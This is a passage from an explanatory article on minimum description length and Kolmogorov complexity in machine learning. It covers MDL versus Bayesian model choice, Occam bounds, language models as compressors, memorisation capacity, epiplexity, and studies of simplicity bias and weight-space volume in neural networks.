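| Candidates | All programs | Models that a person lists | Models that a person lists |
| Source of the weights | Program lengths on a reference machine | A prior, usually read as degrees of belief | A code designed to keep the worst-case regret small |
| Result | An average of all predictions | A probability for each model | The model with the shortest total |
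| Computable? | No | Usually, at least approximately | Usually, at least approximately |
| Assumption about the source of the data | Some program can compute its probabilities | On a strict reading, one of the models is true | None, though proofs that it finds the truth assume that a listed model is true |

MDL and Bayesian model choice often give nearly the same numbers. A uniform prior over the coin's bias gives the 70 heads exactly the same probability as Laplace's rule. The 8.7-bit difference from the fair coin then means that the flips are about 430 times as probable under the biased family as under the fair coin. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, matches NML more and more closely as the data grow.

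Bayesian inference and MDL differ in what the prior means. A strict Bayesian who assigns prior probabilities to a set of models is certain that one of them is true, even when everyone knows they are all rough approximations. An MDL user uses these probabilities only to get short codes. MDL also allows codes that do not correspond to any Bayesian prior. For instance, the NML distributions for 100 and 101 flips are inconsistent as forecasts of a single process.

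MDL can give poor results when all the candidate models are wrong. Grünwald and John Langford found classification problems of this kind in which MDL keeps choosing models that are too complex, however much data it gets. Grünwald calls this "a bit ironic", since Rissanen designed MDL not to depend on a true model. Bayesian methods can also fail in such cases.

### Whether MDL approximates Solomonoff induction

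Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue instead that Solomonoff's method is the fundamental one, and that MDL and several other statistical principles are computable approximations to it. They remark that some experts told them these connections were obvious, while others denied that they existed.

The case for their view is easiest to see with a two-part code. By Bayes' rule, the most probable hypothesis given the data minimises log₂(1/P(H)) + log₂(1/P(D|H)), where P(H) is the hypothesis's prior probability. If P(H) is 2^(−K(H)), a prior similar to Solomonoff's, the first term becomes K(H), the length of the shortest program for the hypothesis. Nobody can compute K(H), but replacing it with the length of H in some practical code gives Rissanen's formula.

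This view has some historical support. Kolmogorov's 1965 paper inspired Rissanen, though Rissanen did not know Solomonoff's work at the time. Grünwald describes practical MDL as a scaled-down version of Solomonoff's approach, and Yang and colleagues still call MDL a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity.

The view that MDL approximates Kolmogorov complexity fits two-part codes better than NML, whose complexity term counts distinguishable distributions and does not approximate the length of any program. Even for two-part codes, "approximation" is a weak claim, because nothing limits the gap between the practical code length and K(H). Sterkenburg showed that one can call any computable prediction method an approximation to Solomonoff induction by choosing a suitable machine. Li and Vitányi's account explains why the two-part code has its form, but it does not make theorems about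 K apply to MDL's code lengths.

### A test on neural networks

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when training penalises the length of the network's description. Regularisation is an extra penalty that discourages a network from memorising its training data. The standard penalties are the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) and the sum of their squares (L2). Both favour small weights, but a small weight can still hold a lot of information in its digits, in principle enough to encode a whole library.

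Abudy and colleagues replaced these penalties with the number of bits needed to describe the network's units, connections and weights. They wrote each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) takes fewer bits than the smaller number 0.02234 (1117/50,000). They then added the surprisal of the training data, which gives a two-part code.

The networks had to predict the next symbol in strings from six small artificial languages. One consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and another adds the same number of c's. Two consist of correctly nested brackets, one with a single kind of bracket and the other with two kinds. The other two are nested sums of ones and a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, the researchers had a "golden" network that predicts the true probabilities essentially perfectly. They included it at the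 start of the search to see whether the search would keep or abandon it under each penalty.

The search used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. In one experiment it could change both the architecture and the weights, and in another only the weights. The table shows how far the surprisal of the test strings was above the theoretical optimum, as a range over the six languages.

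| Penalty | Architecture and weights | Weights only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description length | −0.4% to 2.0% | 0.0% to 0.8% |
| L1 | 0.1% to 16.1% | 0.1% to 12.7% |
| L2 | 1.4% to 21.3% | 0.0% to 39.3% |
| None, with a limit on size | 0.6% to 39.4% | 0.1% to 38.4% |

A score can fall slightly below the optimum because the test set is finite. Most of the advantage comes from the harder languages. When only the weights could change, every method stayed within 1.3% of the optimum on the three simplest languages.

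The description-length penalty also shrank some of the golden networks. The one for nested sums went from 967 to 431 bits with no loss of accuracy. The one for English went from 870 to 414 bits, but the smaller network gave zero probability to some symbols that did occur. Its score would have been infinite if the researchers had not replaced the zeros with tiny probabilities.

These results show that the description-length penalty can preserve a good solution, which is easier than finding one. The golden network for one kind of bracket had come from an earlier search with the same penalty, so the penalty unsurprisingly kept it. The networks were also tiny, and the method does not work with gradient descent, the usual way of training, because the description length changes in jumps instead of smoothly as a weight changes.

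Abudy and colleagues ran gradient descent from golden networks for three of the languages, with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or no penalty. Test performance got slightly worse in every case, and description lengths under the particular code they used rose steeply. Without a penalty, the encoded weights of the network for a's and b's grew from 274 bits to 5,524.

### From a code length to Kolmogorov complexity

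The predictions of that last network hardly changed. Its surprisal on the test strings went from 0.1% to 0.2% above the optimum, while its description became 20 times as long. The original 274 bits, with the architecture and a decoder, are enough for a program that makes nearly the same predictions, so what the network does had not become 20 times as complex.

The upper bound on K(x) for computable distributions carries over to any code C that a program can decode. If L_C(x) is the length of x in that code, then

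K(x) ≤ L_C(x) + K(C) + c,

where K(C) is the length of the shortest decoder and c is a constant. A short description therefore implies a low K only if the code is also simple. The code in which "1" stands for the 100 flips has a decoder that contains all the flips, so it shows nothing about their complexity. With a prequential code for labels, the decoder includes the whole training procedure and the inputs that go with the labels.

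The inequality gives no lower limit on K. For example, any code for biased coins needs at least about 469,000 bits to encode the million-bit string with a one at every tenth place, but a 208-bit Python program prints it. A gap this large would be practically impossible if the string came from a biased coin, but MDL does not assume that it did.

Grünwald and Vitányi say that many file compressors produce output close in size to the Kolmogorov complexity, K, for most of the strings that people want to compress, but this guarantees nothing about any particular string. This makes comparisons between code lengths especially risky. If one hypothesis takes 500 bits in some code and another takes 800, the second may still have the lower K, because both numbers are only upper limits on K.

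## What it means to say that learning is compression

The MDL principle treats learning from data and compressing them as the same activity. Researchers often shorten this to "learning is compression", which can mean three different things. The first is that a learner who chooses from few hypotheses will do well on new data. The second is that anything that predicts data well can also compress them well. The third and strongest is that a learner who compresses data well has found the program that produced them. Mathematicians have proved the first two claims. Neither implies the third, which is false if secure cryptography is possible.

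### Choosing from few hypotheses

Suppose a learner has a finite set H of rules for telling spam from other email. It receives m independent examples with correct labels and picks a rule that fits them all. Call a rule bad if it mislabels more than a fraction ε of new emails from the same source. A bad rule labels each example correctly with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that even one of them fits is at most |H| × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

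m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

This is the Occam bound, which Goldberg and colleagues trace to work from 1987. With 2^100 rules, about 7,400 examples are enough for the learner to be 99% sure that its error rate is at most 1%. Doubling the number of rules requires about 69 more examples.

The bound uses combinatorial information, the logarithm of the number of rules, and does not depend on how long the rules are. A set of 1,000 random lookup tables, each of which fills a hard disk, gives the same guarantee as a set of 1,000 one-line rules, provided one rule in the set fits the data. Short programs do have a guarantee, because at most 2^L rules have programs of L bits or fewer, but a rule can do well on new data without having a short program.

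A weighted version of the bound replaces the count with a prior. Give each rule h a prior probability P(h), and allow a probability of δ × P(h) that h is bad and still fits. These allowances add up to at most δ. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all the examples therefore has an error rate of at most

(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The guarantee now depends on the surprisal of the chosen rule under the prior P. The proof requires only that someone fixes P before seeing the examples, so P can favour long programs instead of short ones. The bound is useful if P gives a high probability to a rule that fits the examples, which depends on the task. Yang and colleagues use a related bound, due to Blum and Langford, that also allows for mistakes on the training examples.

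A learner can also compress the examples instead of the rule. Goldberg and colleagues describe a learner that looks for an unknown upright rectangle, given points marked as inside or outside it. The learner keeps only the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of the inside points and draws the smallest upright rectangle around them. This rectangle labels every example correctly, and a similar bound applies because all the other examples serve as a test. The coordinates of the four points may have endless digits, so the rectangle may have no short description, except for someone who already has the examples and only needs to know which four to use. Learning and compression coincide in this sense, at least for yes-or-no rules. Moran and Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that every learnable class of such rules has a compression scheme that keeps a limited number of examples.

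### Prequential regret and new data

Counting the possible settings of a neural network's weights gives no useful guarantee. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so the Occam bound requires about 1.1 billion examples to guarantee an error rate of 1%. Networks of this size learn from far fewer. The weighted bound could explain this if training tends to end at weights with low surprisal under some prior, but someone would have to find that prior and calculate the surprisal.

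Yang and colleagues propose estimating the surprisal from the training run. They use the regret of the prequential code, which is how many more bits it takes to encode the labels with that code than with the final network.

Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 99 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. All were ResNets, a standard design for image networks, with different depths, training settings and random seeds. For each network, they compared the regret with the generalisation gap, which is how much worse the network does on new images than on its training images. The table gives correlations for CIFAR-10. "Loss" is the average surprisal of the correct label.

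| Measure | Gap in loss | Gap in error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Estimated information in the weights and internal activity together | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Estimated information in the weights alone | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On CIFAR-100 the correlations for the regret were also above 0.9.

Yang and colleagues support the method with a theorem. If training involves no randomness, the average regret is at least the average surprisal of the final weights, under the distribution of weights that training would produce from the same images with other possible labels. The theorem assumes that the final network gives the true labels at least as high a probability as would someone inferring them from the images, the training procedure and the final weights. Yang and colleagues say that nobody can check this assumption directly, and that it fails for networks that fit their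 training data badly or memorise them strongly. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had a negative regret, which cannot be an upper limit on any description length.

The assumption is doubtful for ordinary networks too. Changing one training label usually changes at least the last digits of some weights, so the exact weights may reveal all the labels. In that case, the assumption would require the final network to assign probability 1 to every training label.

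The bound on test errors that Yang and colleagues derive for this kind of training doesn't rule out any number of errors. Its prior must also specify which m of the m + n examples are for training, so no description has a prior above 1/N, where N is the number of ways to divide the examples into training and test sets. The bound therefore has to allow for events with a probability of 1/N. A mistake on every test example can be such an event, because if a rule is wrong on exactly n examples, a random division puts all n in the test set with probability 1/N.

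The evidence is therefore the correlation between regret and the generalisation gap, which has a simpler explanation. Each block of labels is new to the network that encodes it, so the length of the prequential code already measures how well earlier versions of the network predicted labels they had not seen. A network that predicted unseen labels badly throughout training will probably have a large gap at the end. The regret looks like a practical way to estimate generalisation without a test set, but the experiment does not show that short descriptions cause generalisation.

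### Predictors as compressors

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a lossless compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each bit of the message, it divides the current interval in proportion to the predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1, and keeps the part for the actual bit.

Suppose the predictor always gives 0 a probability of 3/4, and the message is 001. The first 0 leaves the interval from 0 to 0.75, and the second leaves 0 to 0.5625. The 1 then leaves the top quarter of that, from about 0.422 to 0.5625. The final interval has length 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4, or about 0.14, which is the probability of the message.

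The encoder sends a binary string whose interval lies inside the final one. Here 1000 works, because its interval runs from 0.5 to 0.5625. The decoder runs the same predictor and repeats the divisions. The interval for 1000 lies in the lower three quarters, so the first bit of the message is 0, and the decoder recovers the remaining bits in the same way. The encoder can always find a string less than 2 bits longer than the surprisal of the whole message, which is a negligible excess for long messages.

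The decoder recovers the message even if the predictor is poor, as long as both sides compute identical probabilities. Poor predictions only make the code longer. If messages come from a distribution D and the predictor's distribution is μ, the average length is, apart from the rounding,

H(D) + KL(D‖μ),

where KL(D‖μ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(D(x)/μ(x)) over messages from D. It is never negative, and it is zero only if μ equals D.

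A language model gives probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and its basic training minimises the average surprisal of the tokens that follow. With arithmetic coding, this is the same as minimising the length of the compressed text. This link between prediction and compression is an identity about probabilistic information, so it doesn't depend on any theory of how the model works inside.

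Schmidhuber and Heil used a small neural network to compress text this way in 1996. In 2023 Delétang and colleagues did the same with large language models, and found that the models could also compress images and audio. They also ran the method in reverse, using the file compressor gzip to generate data. A continuation that adds c bits to the compressed file gets a weight of 2^(−c), and the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

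How well a language model compresses text in practice depends on whether its weights count toward the compressed size. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights, which take up about 32 gigabytes, and about 7 terabytes of training text. Counting the weights adds less than 0.5% of the size of the text. But for someone who wants to send a one-gigabyte file, the weights are 32 times as large as the file itself.

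Public compression contests count everything the decoder needs as part of the compressed size. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports results for one gigabyte of Wikipedia as of September 2026. Gzip reduces it to about 323 megabytes, and the best entry, which uses neural networks, reduces it to about 97 megabytes, or 0.78 bits per byte. Both figures include the program. Another leading entry avoids sending trained weights by learning from the text as it goes, which makes it a prequential code.

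A compression rate is an average, so errors in rare cases barely affect it. If a model gives the correct token a probability 1,000 times too low once in every million tokens, the compressed text grows by only about 10 bits per million tokens. Goldberg and colleagues note that a compressor with a good overall rate may still predict inaccurately after particular prefixes.

### How much language models memorise

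Morris and colleagues used compression to measure how much information a model stores about particular training texts. They began with Shannon's theory, in which the natural measure is the mutual information between the dataset and the trained model. Calculating this requires probabilities for all the datasets and models that might have occurred, but there is only one of each, and entropy can't be determined from a single sample. So they switched to Kolmogorov complexity and counted a text as memorised to the extent that its shortest description becomes shorter when the model is available.

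They then subtract whatever can be explained by a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the data. A model that answers "What is 2^100?" correctly may have memorised the answer or may be able to multiply. They count only the part that general ability does not explain as "unintended memorization".

In the main experiment, each training sequence consisted of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so every sequence had 704 bits of information and there was nothing general to learn. Morris and colleagues trained models with about 100,000 to 20 million weights on datasets of different sizes. The models memorised small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total amount memorised stopped increasing at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

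With ordinary web text, models memorised individual passages until the dataset exceeded their capacity. After that they memorised less and predicted new text better. When the dataset was large and free of duplicates, models could complete passages from it hardly more often than unseen passages. If the figure of 3.6 bits per weight also holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights can store about 3.6 gigabytes. That is about 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens, so such a model can hold only a tiny part of its training text word for word.

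The definition uses K, but K is uncomputable, so the measurements use surprisal instead. This matters little for truly random sequences. Their complexity is almost certainly close to 704 bits each, and the surprisal under the model is an upper limit on what remains to be described, so the measured saving is a lower limit on the real one. For ordinary text, both terms are only upper limits, so their difference could be too high or too low.

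If the random tokens come from a pseudorandom generator, as they usually do on computers, the whole dataset has a short program consisting of the generator, its starting value and a few settings. The dataset's K may then be only a few thousand bits, and no model can shorten its description by more than that. Taken literally, the definition implies that even the largest models memorised almost nothing. The result of 3.6 bits per weight makes sense only for an observer who cannot work out the starting value.

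### Why compression need not find the program

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that look like coin tosses. More precisely, no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from real coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. (In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.) Such generators exist if one-way functions do.

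Suppose a generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because there are only 2^256 seeds. The Kolmogorov complexity of any output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator and a few bits to specify the output length. Limiting the program's running time barely changes this bound, because the generator is fast. The output is highly regular by all these measures, and someone with unlimited time could find the seed by trying every possibility.

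Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, proves that an efficient predictor learns none of this regularity. Let U be the distribution of fair coin tosses and μ the predictor's distribution. If μ predicts the generator's output for random seeds at least as well as U does, then KL(U‖μ) is negligible, which means that μ is nearly identical to U.

This is because the number of extra bits that μ needs for a string x, log₂(1/μ(x)) − n, could be used to test whether x came from the generator or from coin tosses. The average of this number over coin tosses is KL(U‖μ), which is never negative. Its average over the generator's output is zero or less, because μ does at least as well as U there. If the two averages differed noticeably, the number would help to tell the generator from coin tosses, which is impossible by assumption. The averages are therefore nearly equal, so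 both are close to zero.

The theorem assumes that μ gives no string an extremely small probability, a condition that language models normally meet. It covers every predictor of polynomial size and running time, whatever its weights, so better training would not prevent the failure.

The proven claims about learning do not imply that a learner finds the program that generated the data. Arithmetic coding works with any probabilities, including those of coin tosses. The Occam bound guarantees accurate answers on examples from the same source, but many different mechanisms can give the same answers. If a rule must predict whether the next bit of a generator's output will be 1, the bound may apply to a set of rules that are all wrong half the time. The learner then finds no rule that fits a long list of examples.

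### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

In January 2026 Marc Finzi and colleagues introduced a measure for observers with limited computing power in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. It is a two-part code with a time limit. Let X be a random dataset and T a limit on running time. Consider every program P that can, within this limit, both calculate the probability of any dataset and draw random samples. Let P* be the one that minimises

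|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over X. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average surprisal of the data under P*. Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can use, and time-bounded entropy what remains as noise. Sophistication makes a similar division for a single string, but allows unlimited time.

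For the pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed and a million bits of output, the measures are as follows.

| Measure | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Shannon entropy | At most 256 |
| Kolmogorov complexity of one output | At most 256 plus the length of the generator |
| Time-bounded entropy, for a polynomial-time observer | Nearly 1,000,000 |
| Epiplexity, for the same observer | A small constant |

A single output can look like noise and still have a short, fast program, because that program contains the seed that generated the output. P* must assign probabilities to the outputs of all seeds, and no fast program does this noticeably better than treating each bit as a fair coin toss.

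Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to explain three apparent paradoxes. In the first, deterministic processing cannot increase Shannon entropy and can increase K by at most the length of the processing program. Yet AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started from little more than the rules and ended up with megabytes of useful weights. They explain this by showing that computation can create both noise and structure for an observer with limited computing power.

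One test of this used cellular automata, in which a fixed rule updates each cell in a row from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Language models were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so nearly everything counted as noise. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly and learned the most structure. The three programs that produced the data were almost equally short.

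The second paradox concerns the order of the data. Entropy and K give a pair the same total whichever part comes first, but order matters when computing time is limited. For example, multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of order by training models on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which can be worked out by applying the moves in turn. The other gave the final position first, so the models had to infer how the game might have reached it. The second format was harder to predict but produced a higher epiplexity. After further training, models from both formats solved chess puzzles equally well, but those that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

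The third paradox concerns the claim that a model trained to match a distribution should need nothing beyond the process that generated it. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story, a model has to work it out from the clues, even though the author may have chosen the murderer first and never had to solve the case.

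In one experiment, rule 30 was applied four times to a row of 32 random cells, and some of the original cells were hidden from the model. Generating such data is easy, but a good predictor has to work backwards to the hidden cells. The computation needed for the best predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. Epiplexity also rose with that number, as long as it was small.

### Measuring epiplexity

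Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. Their simpler estimate is the area between a training run's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss averages 4 bits per token over a million tokens and ends at 3 bits, the estimate is a million bits. For random data the loss never falls, and for very simple data it falls at once, so the area is small in both cases.

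This area is essentially the prequential regret that Yang and colleagues measured. They compare networks on the same task, where a smaller regret goes with a smaller generalisation gap. Finzi and colleagues instead compare datasets and look for a large area, because a model may learn more from such datasets that it can use elsewhere.

A more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student network on data sampled from a teacher network. At each step, the code grows only by the difference between their predictions, so it describes the student without also describing a particular dataset. This method takes two to ten times as long to compute as the area under the loss curve and usually gives estimates several times smaller, but the two tend to rank datasets in a similar order. With the same amount of computation for each dataset, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games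 and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was noise.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The area under the loss curve is a difference between two upper bounds, so it is not an upper bound on the length of the program. The argument for it also uses symmetry of information, which fails under a time limit. Assuming that one-way functions exist, they prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as log n, but for a trillion bits log₂ n is only about 40, far below the estimates for real text. They also stress that a model may learn a lot of structure that is useless for a particular new task.

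The estimates depend on which networks the researchers try. In another experiment with rule 54, ordinary networks learned more and more about moving patterns called gliders and their collisions. But with enough computation, a network that repeated the same calculation in a loop did better with a much shorter description, probably because it applied the rule step by step. The estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply, which the researchers would not have seen if they hadn't tried the looped network.

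*Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method of estimating epiplexity gives an easily computed signal that a network could use to increase it directly during training. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as static because it measures how much structure is available, not the resources a learner needs to extract it.

### Whether a predictor contains what produced its data

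People with goals and plans wrote much of the text that language models learn from. A model might predict this text very well without containing the process that produced it, or anything like the writers themselves. Strong prediction alone may therefore not show that there are agents inside the model.

The best efficient predictor of a pseudorandom generator's output contains neither the generator nor the seed, so predicting data well does not always require learning the process that produced it. Human text can also depend on knowledge that no efficient reader can recover. If a writer gives the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves, a model will treat most of the primes' digits as noise, even though the writer knew them.

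A model that learns the structure in its data may use a different mechanism from the one that produced the data. The networks that tracked gliders predicted rule 54 without running it, because running it took more computation than they had. A language model might predict what an angry customer will write from patterns in complaints, without simulating a person who wants a refund. The detective story shows that a predictor may also need abilities that the source did not use, so a model could learn to reason or plan from data produced without reasoning or planning.

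Program length is not much of an obstacle to a detailed model of the writers. If such a model saved only one bit per million tokens, it would save 15 million bits over 15 trillion tokens, and the shortest two-part description would include it if describing the model took fewer bits than that. The model could still be excluded because it takes too long to run or because training fails to find it. Researchers can't tell from the compression rate or the loss whether a network has learned to simulate writers or found a way to make the same predictions with less computation. To find out, they have to examine the network itself or test it where the two mechanisms would behave differently.

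## Which kind of simplicity neural network training favours

A large neural network can represent very many functions that fit its training data. Most of them give wrong answers on new data, but training tends to find one that gives right answers. A common explanation is simplicity bias, a learning method's tendency to favour simpler functions among those that fit the data. Researchers have measured this bias by drawing weights at random, estimating volumes in the space of weights, and checking how many examples networks need before they use a feature, but none of these methods measures program length.

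### Drawing weights at random

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, so random weights may produce some functions far more often than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this on a small network with seven inputs and one output, all either 0 or 1. Such a function gives 0 or 1 for each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions.

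They drew random weights up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. The frequencies closely fitted a formula in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r). This gives the most common function a probability of 1.1% and the thousandth about 1 in 89,000. The formula's probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion draws are only enough to check the first ten or so.

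Relating frequency to simplicity required a measure of complexity for each function's list of answers. Kolmogorov complexity, K, cannot be computed, so the experiment used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when most of the list can be built by copying earlier parts of it. The compressor gzip uses the same idea. Every function that came up frequently had low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

They had expected this because of a bound that Camargo and Louis had published with Kamal Dingle:

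P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x)+b).

Here P(x) is the probability that a random input to some map gives the output x, K̃(x) is a computable stand-in for K(x), and a and b depend on the map but not on x. The bound resembles Levin's coding theorem. Rearranging the general upper limit on K(x) for a draw from P gives a version with the true K, P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+K(P)+c). If the map is simple, only outputs with short programs can be probable.

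The bound is an upper limit that also holds for maps that make every output equally likely, so, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that any map is biased. For lists of 128 bits, the exact version permits any probability up to 1, because the term K(P) has to cover a description of the network, and even a hundred characters of Python take 800 bits. The evidence for simplicity bias in this experiment therefore comes mainly from the measured frequencies rather than the theorem.

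### What Lempel-Ziv complexity can miss

Lempel-Ziv complexity, like any code length, is only an upper bound on K. It is high for the output of a pseudorandom generator, which has a short program but almost no repetition to copy. If random networks hardly ever produce such lists, they appear to favour simplicity under the Lempel-Ziv measure, even though some of the functions they rarely produce have low K.

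A low score may also reflect a very uneven split between zeros and ones rather than a short program. Suppose a function outputs 1 for only five of the 128 inputs. There are about 265 million such functions, so 28 bits are enough to identify one once the number of ones is known. A network whose random weights tend to give nearly constant outputs would therefore appear to favour simplicity, even if the few exceptions followed no pattern.

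Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated the comparison with other measures and found that probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical expression for a function, and with two measures of how easily a change in the input changes the output. The measures picked up different regularities, and the researchers left open which one best captures the regularity of real data. For a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs, they used the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between labels lie around the data and is not a kind of description length.

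### How strong the bias has to be

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the bias by changing the spread of the random starting weights. They again used functions of seven inputs, with a ten-layer network. A spread of 1 gave a strong preference for functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and a spread of 8 gave a weaker one. They trained the networks to make no mistakes on 64 of the 128 input combinations, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with a spread of 8 did much worse than networks with a spread of 1. Yet a spread of 8 still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability.

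Even a preference this large can be too weak to make a simple function likely, because complex functions are so numerous. There are about 2^K functions with a complexity of K bits. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity has the same total probability. If the probability is instead proportional to 2^(−0.9K), a function of 20 bits is still 2^72 times as probable as one of 100 bits, but the 100-bit functions together are 256 times as probable as all the 20-bit functions together. Random weights can therefore be more likely to produce any given simple function than any given complex one, and still produce a complex function nearly every time. In the experiment, the total probability was almost equal across levels of complexity when the spread was 1, and much greater for complex functions when the spread was 8.

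Mingard and colleagues also predicted the outcome of training from random draws of the network's weights. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that random weights produce a function of that complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level fit the training data. For example, a function wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples. The predicted complexities closely matched those from 1,000 training runs. In this small setting, training seems to select functions in roughly the same way as drawing random weights and keeping only the draws that fit the data.

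One referee, in the journal's *Peer Review File*, called the set-up "extremely unrealistic". Mingard and colleagues replied that their network can represent all 2^128 functions and can easily overfit, which is the puzzle they want to explain. They added that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results. They saw the same pattern with photographs and images of digits, but they measured complexity in those tests by the critical sample ratio and could not calculate the chance of fitting the data. They also suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training algorithm adds. In the preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), they left open whether the connection with Solomonoff induction was "superficial or profound".

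### Volume as a description length

Drawing random weights for a language model would almost never produce the same function twice, so counting repeats can't be used to estimate a function's probability. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead start from a trained network and estimate the probability V that random starting weights fall in the region around it where networks behave almost identically. The region's surprisal is log₂(1/V) bits. This is also a description length, because a sender and a receiver who both know the distribution of starting weights need about that many bits to agree on a network in the region. They don't need to specify the exact weights, since neighbouring settings behave alike.

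Scherlis and Belrose's method starts at the trained weights and moves in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount, an average divergence of about 0.014 bits. It repeats this in many directions and combines the distances into an estimate of the volume. A few long directions account for almost all the volume. In a network with a million weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes more than 10^4,000 times as much. A sample nearly always misses the longest directions, so the estimate is nearly always far too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by using information about past gradients to favour directions in which behaviour changes slowly, but they do not know how large the remaining error is.

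Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, has an estimated probability of one in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits. The model can be described in fewer bits than that, because a downloadable file that stores each weight in 32 bits takes only about 1 billion.

Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the totals. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image network normally and a second, "poisoned" one with an extra loss term that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network did worse on new images. By the end of training it also had the smaller volume, and so the longer description. For much of the earlier training it had the larger volume, which they attribute to the extra term slowing its learning.

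These volumes differ from the Oxford frequencies because they cover only the region around one setting of the weights. Shuffling the 40 neurons of a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. There are 40! such orderings, equivalent to 159 bits, and the frequencies include all of them.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which builds on work by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes how fast such a volume shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε above that of the trained network. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving ε therefore adds about λ bits to the description of the region.

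Suppose a network has two weights, and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss of at most ε form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight has no effect. The settings with a loss of at most ε then form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. When all N weights affect the loss independently, λ is N/2. Redundancy among the weights makes it smaller.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used λ to extend the minimum description length principle to neural networks, for which the usual cost of ½ log₂ n bits per parameter does not hold. They prove that for n observations there is a two-part code whose length exceeds that of the ideal code by

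λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The number m also comes from the shape of the low-loss region and usually matters much less than λ. In this code, a candidate network has a code word whose length is the logarithm of 1 over its share of the weight space. The tolerance ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, since more data make a finer description worthwhile. With a λ of 1,000 and a million observations, the main term is about 20,000 bits, whatever the number of weights. For a network with a million weights that all matter independently, it would be about 10 million bits.

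The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one source and that the network can represent that source exactly. The code is also specific to the architecture, because only candidates that take up a lot of that architecture's weight space have short code words.

In experiments on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, models with higher estimates of λ were harder to compress. When they were compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relation was linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ of models this large, so the experiments show only that two practical estimates of complexity agree.

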